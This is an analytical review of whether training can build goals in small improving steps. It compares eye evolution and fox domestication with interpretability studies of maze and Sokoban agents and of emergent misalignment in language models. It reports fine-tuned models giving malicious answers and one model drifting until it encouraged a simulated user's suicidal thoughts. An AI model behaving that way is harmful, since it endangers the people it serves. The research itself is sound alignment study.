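In this formula, $m$ is the average size of the feature, $V$ is its variation relative to that average, $i$ is the strength of selection and $h^2$ is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. The estimate uses 0.5 for $h^2$ and 0.01 for both $i$ and $V$, which gives a change of 0.005% per generation. At that rate the whole route takes about 364,000 generations.

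*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this model of eye evolution is theoretical, although people sometimes call it a simulation. The model starts with tissue that already responds to light and assumes that selection always favours sharper vision. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, which lets users vary the model's settings, gives it preliminary support but mentions its restriction to the eye's geometry as a possible weakness. A sharper image does not help an animal whose nervous system cannot use it, and the model does not cover how that ability evolved.

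Even so, the model shows that an organ can improve at every small step of its evolution and still end up with parts it cannot work without, as an eye cannot see without its retina. Nilsson and Pelger also argued convincingly that evolution could reach such an eye, by naming a starting point and a series of small changes and calculating that each one improved the image. To argue in the same way that training can reach some goal, researchers would need to identify a series of small changes in a network and show that each one improves the training score.

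### Breeding a tendency into foxes

A goal is a tendency to behave in certain ways, so an inherited behaviour that depends on many genes may be a closer counterpart to it than an eye is. In the best-known experiment on such a behaviour, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk in 1959. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms. According to *Human Social Evolution*, his team bred from about the tamest 10% of each generation.

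*Genetics of behavior in the silver fox* (Kukekova, Temnykh and colleagues, 2011) describes a scoring system that gave partial credit. Foxes scored up to 1 if they came for food but avoided people or bit when handled, up to 2 if they put up with petting, and up to 3 if they wagged their tails and whined in a friendly way. Foxes that sought people out and licked them as dogs do scored up to 4. If the breeders had accepted only this last group, they would probably have had few or no foxes to start with. In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut recalls that these "elite" foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation but eventually reached about 70%.

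Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* gives the elite share as 10% in the seventh generation. This fivefold increase in one generation may have been part of a gradual change in tameness. If tameness follows a bell curve and a fox counts as elite above some fixed point, the average has to rise by only 0.8 standard deviations to take the elite share from 2% to 10%. The tamest 10% of a generation are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above its mean, so this rise is possible if their pups inherit a little under half of that advantage.

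Crossing foxes also provides evidence that removing parts cannot. Belyaev's institute had bred a second strain for aggression. Kukekova and colleagues scored 1,003 foxes from the two strains and various crosses between them on 98 yes-or-no traits, such as whether the fox wagged its tail. The combination of traits that captured the most variation ran from aggressive to tame and accounted for 33% of it. The next ran roughly from bold to shy and accounted for 9%. First-generation hybrids scored between the two strains on the aggressive-to-tame scale, and in further crosses the average score rose with the share of tame ancestry. So about half of the tame strain's genetic differences produced, on average, something like half of the tameness, whereas a mousetrap with half its parts does not work at all. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports a smaller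 study of behaviour and stress in which hybrids of tame foxes and ordinary Finnish farm foxes were also intermediate.

Kukekova and colleagues found that crossbred foxes often showed "fragmented or reshuffled elements" of the two strains' behaviour, so a halfway tame fox is not always mildly tame. A fox with this mix of behaviours resembles Geraldine, whose dispositions fit a belief in some situations and not in others.

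The genetic influences do not simply add up, either. One region of chromosome 12 affected tameness differently in two groups of foxes. The groups had mostly the same hybrid parents but mostly different tame parents, so the region's effect may depend on genes elsewhere. In rats, researchers found five interacting locations that influence tameness. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* compared the two fox strains at 48,294 places in the genome and found that variant frequencies differed significantly at 68 of them. Overall, tameness seems to lie between the average and the product in the maze examples, and closer to the average.

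### What the critics of the fox experiment found

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which had been breeding foxes since the late 19th century. A photograph from 1922 shows a promoter of the trade holding one of the foxes. Belyaev therefore did not start with wild animals, and his team mostly made existing genetic variants more common. This makes the foxes a better model of fine-tuning, which also starts from existing tendencies, than of training from random parameters, and only weak evidence that selection can build a new tendency from nothing.

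Lord and colleagues add that large genetic differences can arise by chance in such small populations, so some of the 68 differences may have nothing to do with behaviour. But chance is a poor explanation for why each strain changed in the direction its breeders chose. Upbringing is also a poor explanation, because the Novosibirsk team had untamed mothers raise tame pups and tame mothers raise untamed pups, and concluded that the difference in behaviour was genetic.

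Lord and colleagues found that, decades before the experiment, the Canadian foxes already had most of the features of domestic animals that popular accounts often attribute to selection for tameness alone, such as floppy ears and white patches. Pups whose ears stayed floppy for longer than usual made up 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the unselected ones. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria for a domestication trait are too strict. Until that dispute is settled, the foxes are not good evidence that training one tendency will also produce unrelated ones. The change in the foxes' behaviour is not in doubt, and Lord and colleagues call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics.

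An elite fox whimpers, comes closer and licks. These are different ways of getting human contact, so the fox has a goal in the loose sense. Much of the change in the foxes may simply be a loss of fear. Nothing in the experiment required a fox to plan, so we can learn little from it about goals that are achieved only at the end of a long plan.

### Pope's and Byrnes's objections

Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, distrusts all comparisons between evolution and AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable and that methods for keeping them safe will then fail. People who predict this often cite how quickly humans outstripped other animals.

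Pope replies that evolution works on two levels. Selection adjusts genes, genes build a brain, and the brain learns. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Almost all of that learning used to be lost when the person died. Once culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of it, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution had allowed. AI developers do not discard a billion steps of learning for each one they keep, so Pope expects no similar jump from this cause.

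Pope also disputes the common argument that evolution "trained" humans to have children and that modern humans' use of contraception shows how a trained goal can go wrong in new surroundings. Pope says that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, because each person's brain learns afresh from that person's own experience. This is a good point about anything people learn, but it is less convincing about inborn drives. Selection shaped the taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and people still have it now that sugar is plentiful.

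*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes that Pope claims only that human history supports no side, including his own. Others have drawn opposite lessons from that history. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, since intelligence enormously increased human reproduction. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker expects an AI's goals to look nothing like its training objective, and another, Simplicia, answers that developers routinely train systems for very specific tasks.

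The best reply to Pope applies Pope's own test of whether the same mechanism operates in both cases. The irreducible-complexity argument requires only a search that takes small steps and keeps what improves a score, regardless of brains, culture or the number of levels. Whitelam and colleagues showed how closely mutation and gradient descent match in that respect. The two-level structure is also less foreign to AI than it was in 2023, because some models now produce very long chains of reasoning between parameter updates.

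Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability). Byrnes prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the developers' code, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained network. Byrnes rejects the view that an outer process such as gradient descent will search for an inner program, do most of the designing, and produce a program that is intelligent by itself. Byrnes thinks automated search is good at finding programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so Byrnes expects people to keep designing them.

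Byrnes acknowledged that gradient descent had produced a kind of learning inside GPT-3, an early large language model, but doubted that this kind would be enough for AGI. Language models have since become much more capable in much the same way, which counts against that forecast. Byrnes's preferred analogy is still useful because it compares a network's goals with what a person learns instead of with an organ. The question of partial credit remains, since training still has to build those goals in small steps. Pope also considers lifetime learning the better comparison, but adds that it is very easy to improve on the comparison with evolution.

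### Counting is a different argument

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares two counting arguments. The first is the creationist claim that evolution could never have found a working protein because so few possible proteins work. The second is the claim that training will almost certainly produce a hostile AI because so few possible minds share human values. Gyges answers that neither search is a random draw. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other, and developers likewise build new AI systems from human data and earlier systems.

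This is a fair reply to anyone who treats training as a random draw, but it does not answer the irreducible-complexity argument, which already assumes a search by small improving steps. Gyges says that evolution can climb only where the landscape is smooth and cannot jump up a cliff, but the irreducible-complexity argument is that there is such a cliff.

Creationists use the counting argument and the argument from irreducible complexity to support the same conclusion. In debates about AI, the two arguments usually support opposite conclusions, because counting suggests that dangerous goals are likely, while irreducible complexity suggests that training can't reach some of them in small steps. Both arguments could fail, in which case small steps could lead to a dangerous goal but might not be likely to.

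## What do experiments inside trained networks show about where goals are?

When a network processes a maze or a sentence, its parameters stay fixed, but it computes a new set of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these activations, or overwrite some of them and watch how the network's behavior changes. If the network stored its goal in a single slot, overwriting that slot should make it pursue a different goal with the same skill. If many components produced the goal together, overwriting one of them should usually have a smaller effect. In practice, the results are harder to interpret, because a component can have a large effect without storing the goal, and researchers can miss components that do store it.

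### A network that looks for cheese

The founding experiment of this kind studied an agent that moves a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. During training the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, so whenever training rewarded going to the cheese, it also rewarded going to that corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

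Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the cheese to the square where the paths split, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. The longer any of these was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

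Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the maze affects which one it follows. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese is the most interesting of the three distances, because an agent that only weighed cheese against walking time would ignore it. But the evidence for its influence is weak. Removing it lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Across 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, its estimated effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

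About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. By looking at these maps, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They ran the agent in one maze while replacing these 11 channels with their values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Most of the channels' influence on this choice therefore seems to come from the position of the cheese.

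A second test gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in that maze, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place in both mazes. So the cheese's position accounted for only about a third of the effect. Replacing 11 other randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by 0.5% to 0.6%. An average over the whole maze may understate the channels' importance, though, because the cheese should matter most at the few squares where paths divide.

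The most striking result came from changing just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network. When the researchers set an activation in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner.

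To measure this, the researchers calculated how likely the agent was to take the direct path to each square and converted the result into an average probability per step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, that difference doubles the chance of walking straight to the target, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other, undiscovered cheese-seeking machinery. That is plausible, but the edit was also a crude imitation of the activity that real cheese produces, which could explain part of the gap.

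It is also unclear whether these edits changed the agent's goal. The 11 channels seem to represent where the cheese is, so editing them may have sent the agent to a different place without changing its goal of reaching the cheese. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers recorded the activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if there were none.

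Adding the same difference did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly. With a similar edit for the top-right corner, adding the difference strengthened corner-seeking, while subtracting it had no effect. The researchers could also weaken cheese-seeking and strengthen corner-seeking at the same time. This fits shard theory's prediction that the pieces of an agent's motivation can be adjusted separately.

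Later experiments on the same network compared where it represents cheese with where cheese affects its behaviour. In open grids without walls, adding cheese changed the agent's moves near the cheese but made almost no difference far away. Yet simple classifiers could detect from the activations in nearly every layer whether the grid contained cheese. Activations in the late layers responded most strongly when the agent was next to the cheese, and the response had largely faded about four squares away along the diagonal. Without cheese, the agent headed for the corner reliably only near the edges of the grid. These grids were unlike anything in training, and nobody altered the late layers to test whether they caused the fading. Still, the network clearly can represent cheese in nearly every layer without tending to pursue it from every position.

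### Agents that learned to plan

The strongest evidence for a clean internal mechanism comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents learned by reinforcement and had no built-in way to simulate the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations for each square. The probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. In some levels, the agent's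 first route was blocked, and the arrows shifted to a longer one.

A probe can pick up information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They used the probes' directions to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to steer the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of levels, respectively.

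In a similar network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read the plan without probes because 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of it directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. The network starts a path at each box and each target and extends it one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If a box has two routes, the stronger one suppresses the other. They found the same main parts in four other networks they trained separately.

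When they erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 of the 59, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. Erasing 63% of the 59 channels thus caused about 72% of the drop from erasing them all, so the planning machinery degrades gradually, unlike a mousetrap. It is also distributed over dozens of channels in three layers, but people can still describe how it works, so distributed machinery does not have to be messy in Carlsmith's sense.

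The length of the agent's plans is also a matter of degree. The agent had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it could solve a 40 by 40 level when the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the parameters that extend its paths. Training could presumably have strengthened these parameters gradually, but that would have helped little on the smaller boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. They point out that the activations act as scores for possible moves and differ from the training reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, but a path's activation does not fall as the path gets longer. The agent still tends to take short paths, because a short path is usually the first to connect a box to a target.

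This is good evidence that training can build a planner, but weaker evidence that it builds a goal slot. Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, so an experimenter might be able to send boxes to the wrong squares by editing those channels, much as Mini and colleagues sent the mouse to imaginary cheese. But the aim of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into the mechanism that starts paths at boxes and targets, and neither team tried to give the planner a different aim. The agent only played one game with one aim, so nothing in training favored making that aim replaceable.

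### Persona directions in language models

In language models, researchers look for directions in the activations that correspond to a style of behaviour. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

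Because of superposition, single activations in a language model are often hard to interpret. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learned to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature in turn by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations.

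The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the experiment from the aligned ones.

Nine other features also had strong effects, so no single feature controls bad behaviour. Their effects differed too. The toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm did produce errors. Each fine-tuned model had a mixture of bad behaviours that matched no single feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that text prediction had already taught the model many personas, and that fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones because they make the bad training answers more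 probable. If they are right, even a slightly stronger toxic persona lowers the training loss a little.

When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A behavioural test may therefore miss a tendency that is present to a small degree inside the network.

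In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped a wider range of personas by having three models play 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost, and averaging the activations for each. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters. The leading direction ran from fantastical characters to helpful professionals, with the models' usual assistant persona at the professional end. In one model, nearly the same directions were present before the training that turned it into an assistant.

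Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to say they were someone else. They could also drift that way without steering in long conversations, especially with a distressed user. In one test with a simulated user, a model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers prevented this by keeping its activations within the normal range on the axis.

A model can therefore be more or less in its assistant persona. The statistical method that Lu and colleagues used ranks directions by how much variation they explain, so it always produces a leading one, which makes the small number of directions less impressive. The persona directions also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

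### Adding, removing and replacing

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that features that cause misalignment when added to a model often, but not always, reduce it when subtracted. They steered four open models with about 30 promising features each. Steering with one feature in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning had never made more than 35% misaligned. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But in two of the models, the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably reduce it when subtracted.

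Suppose the cheese agent has ten identical components, none of which is a goal slot. Each outputs 1 when there is cheese and 0 when there is none, and the agent goes for cheese if the total is above 5. When there is cheese, removing one component leaves a total of 9 and the agent still goes for it, so the component seems irrelevant. In a maze with no cheese, setting the same component to 6 sends the agent after cheese that isn't there, so the component seems to control the agent completely. If there is cheese already, raising the component doesn't change what the agent does, which may be why adding the cheese difference had no effect on the real agent.

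Vetter and colleagues also suppressed misalignment without changing a misaligned feature. After fine-tuning on harmful medical data, Llama, an open model from Meta, gave misaligned answers 22.9% of the time. Strengthening a feature for the assistant role reduced this to 1.7%. Because an intervention can suppress a tendency by strengthening a competing one, its success does not show where the suppressed tendency is.

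| What the researcher does | What a clear effect establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads information from activations | The information is there | Whether the network uses it |
| Adds a direction or raises a value | The network can behave this way when pushed | Whether this is why it normally behaves this way |
| Removes a component | The network's behaviour now depends on it | Whether it holds the goal or only passes something on |
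| Replaces activations with those from another maze or model | A difference between the two cases passes through this point | Where the difference comes from |

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, both added and removed the same directions in one model with 14 billion parameters. To find them, Nadaf had the original model read identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the two readings gave a set of four directions for each of four topics. On average, these sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. The model therefore had a fairly general representation of a reckless speaker before any harmful fine-tuning.

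Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers, and the rate rose with the dose to 45.4%. Different questions might each have switched abruptly at a different dose, so the gradual rise does not show that any single answer became misaligned by degrees. Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have done more than block the spread of that behaviour to other topics.

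Nadaf also removed the directions from the parameter updates. This had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal. Editing the parameters after training failed too. After one such edit, about 97% of the activity had re-formed in the directions that Nadaf had cleared. Researchers can therefore know where a tendency shows up in the activations without knowing which parameters produce it. This matters for the irreducible-complexity argument, because gradient descent can only change parameters.

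Another of Nadaf's measurements comes close to the test of partial credit that the credit formula suggests. For 75 prompts, Nadaf calculated whether the first update of fine-tuning on insecure code would make the model favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one. On average it would, by about 7% more than the first update on the same code presented as teaching material. In plain gradient descent the relation works both ways. If a step that lowers the training loss makes misaligned answers more likely, then a small change that makes them more likely also lowers the loss. (Nadaf used a variant of gradient descent, for which this is only roughly true.)

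An update on ordinary friendly chat pushed slightly harder towards the misaligned answers than the insecure code did, so the result is not strong evidence of partial credit for misalignment. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code also gave no more misaligned answers than those trained on the teaching version. The first update seems to contain a small signal about harmful intent on top of a much larger, unexplained effect.

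### Three misaligned models and five attention heads

Directions describe patterns of activity but do not identify the parts of the network that produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those parts. They made three misaligned versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, by fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

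Researchers compared three misaligned versions of a model with the original. For each of 368 attention heads, they copied the head's output from a misaligned version into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the direction typical of misaligned answers. Three heads were among the five with the largest effects in all three versions. If each version's top five were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand. However, all three versions started from the same model, which may already have used these heads for something similar.

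In the main experiment, the researchers instead replaced the outputs of each misaligned version's five heads with those of the original model while the misaligned version was writing answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
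| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were just as coherent as before, so the replacement did not simply break the models. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. On average, the swapped-in outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, which suggests that the heads function similarly in each version.

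The test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each, and 16 answers to one prompt are much less informative than answers to 16 prompts. For the medical version, the effect was 10.6 percentage points larger for the selected heads than for the random ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 20.2. The effects in the other two versions are large enough to be convincing for these prompts, though nine prompts cover few of the situations in which a model might misbehave.

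The five heads are a tiny part of the network, but the misaligned goal may also depend on parameters outside them. A head's output depends on earlier layers, and fine-tuning had changed parameters throughout the network. Replacing the output therefore removes the effects of any earlier changes that pass through that head. The experiment also removed a tendency without adding another, and a goal slot should allow both.

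The remaining misalignment does not prove that the rest of the goal is distributed, either. The medical version kept 59% of its misaligned answers and the financial version kept 25%, but the researchers had searched only the attention heads in the first 23 of the model's 36 layers and replaced only five. They could have missed hundreds of small contributions or one large one. The same problem applies to Mini and colleagues, who chose their channels by eye from a single point in the network, and to Vetter and colleagues, who could not feasibly search every layer systematically.

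### A direction for being on the right track

Some parts of an agent could be central without holding any particular goal. For example, a planner might keep a running estimate of how likely it is to succeed, and use the same estimate whatever it is trying to do. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that represents this kind of estimate in Qwen3-8B, another small open model.

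They began with 300 written conversations about a guessing game. The player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the first paragraph after the player works out the rule, the researchers subtracted the average activations on the words before the dash from the average on the words after it, because success is assured once the dash is there. The value axis is the average of this difference over all the conversations.

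The axis also worked for 25 rules not used to build it. Given one word from before the successful move and one from after, it ranked them correctly more than 95% of the time. But words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly measure position, and this test doesn't rule that out.

Its effects on other tasks are better evidence. On competition mathematics questions, steering towards high value made the model change course less often and say more often that its answer would be correct. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, steering towards high value led to shorter solutions with fewer comments.

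The researchers then tested whether training could change what the model values. They trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Before training, the target word scored highest on the value axis in 21% of tests, about what chance would give. Afterwards it scored highest in 36.2%, although the training did not use the axis.

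Training had pushed each copy to pick its word every time, yet another word still scored higher in nearly two thirds of the tests, so the preference does not seem to be stored in the axis. The researchers also raised the value of an option in the user's list, and the model did not pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues think the axis reflects the model's confidence in its current course rather than how desirable a word is. On this view, the axis affects how firmly the model pursues whatever it is doing, and the model's particular goals are somewhere else. Almost all of the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers acknowledge that a direction built from a single game may include quirks of that game.

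Even so, the word preferences affected behavior outside the lists. When the researchers asked 20 of the trained copies to use their preferred words as names in a program, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did under steering towards high value. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments when they had to use it. If a later stage of training graded code on how well the model explained it, a preference for "grapefruit" could lower the score, even though nobody had graded the use of that word in a program.

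## Do behavioural tendencies appear gradually or suddenly during training?

Most of the experiments on goals inside networks examined a network after training had finished. To see how a tendency develops, researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. Sometimes a harmful tendency is absent at one checkpoint and strong at the next. Behaviour can change suddenly even if the network's internals change smoothly, and either kind of change can happen while every small step improves the training score. A sudden jump therefore does not show that the tendency needed several parts that improved the score only once all of them were present.

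### How a score can make smooth progress look abrupt

Suppose a model succeeds at a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right independently with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong steps | Loss per step ($-\ln p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 | 0.51 |
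| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 | 0.11 |

The number of wrong steps falls by one in each row, but the success rate stays close to zero for the first few rows and then climbs quickly. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 problems and a success rate of 0.1%, the researcher has a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps in what language models can do arise this way. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the jumps identified by other researchers appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model's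 top choice is the right option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test problems, even the smaller models got some answers completely right.

Some sudden jumps in performance remain even when it is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This measure began to improve only once the text-prediction loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

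Averaging, by contrast, can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten training runs each switch from never cheating to always cheating, the first at step 10, the second at step 20, and so on. The average rate of cheating rises by 10 percentage points every ten steps, although each run changed suddenly. Averaging over many prompts can mislead in the same way. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) avoided pass-or-fail scores by measuring how well an ideal observer could tell text a model produced just before a given point in training from text it produced just after. In the Pythia family of open models, they found some rapid changes that affected many prompts at about the same time, and others that came at different times for different prompts.

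### Why a sudden change does not mean missing credit

In the ten-step task, whether training rewards early progress depends on the score it uses, which may differ from the one a researcher plots. If the model learns from worked examples, its loss falls with each row of the table, so training rewards the improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 even though the model still almost never finishes the task.

If the model instead learns by reinforcement and gets a reward only when all ten steps are right, its expected reward is $p^{10}$. The slope of this reward is $10p^9$, which is about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.5 and 3.9 when $p$ is 0.9. The same small improvement in $p$ therefore raises the expected reward about 200 times as much late in training as it does early on, though the early gain is still above zero. Changing the researcher's measure would not remove this difference, because training itself optimises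 the all-or-nothing score.

Behaviour can change suddenly whether earlier partial progress reduced the loss a lot, a little, or not at all. A sudden internal change is no better as evidence of how much that progress helped. Gradient descent takes its largest steps where the slope is steepest, so a burst of movement in the parameters may only mark the point where further progress reduces the loss fastest. Useful progress can also happen before such a burst, as it did in the parity experiments, where networks improved internally while their loss looked flat.

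Gradual change does not prove that training rewarded the tendency itself, either. The tendency may grow because it overlaps with another one that training rewards, as boldness did in the example of selection for tameness.

### Emergent misalignment, checkpoint by checkpoint

Researchers studying emergent misalignment often have a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and count answers below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. As the average rating falls steadily from 60 to 50, 40 and 30, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%. A graph of that share would stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

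One way around this is to look for a sudden change inside the network. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. Rao and colleagues looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In some runs they trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. In others they started with safe answers, switched to risky ones, and then returned to safe ones.

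The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps and measured whether the added parameters were still moving in the same direction or had turned. In the first phase of one run, the parameters turned sharply at around step 200, but this did not match the changes in the model's answers. In later phases the parameters turned many times, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Spikes in gradient size were no more reliable as a signal.

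This is evidence against a single internal switch that appears in every run, but much weaker evidence about whether the behaviour itself changed gradually. Rao and colleagues tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, with eight questions and the threshold of 30, so they could have missed a gradual rise between tests. Nearly all of their results also come from one model and one set of financial advice.

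Their most useful finding may be that a misaligned model's sudden recovery was largely due to differences in answer length. At first, the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. An abrupt change between phases of training may therefore reflect a difference in the data unrelated to values.

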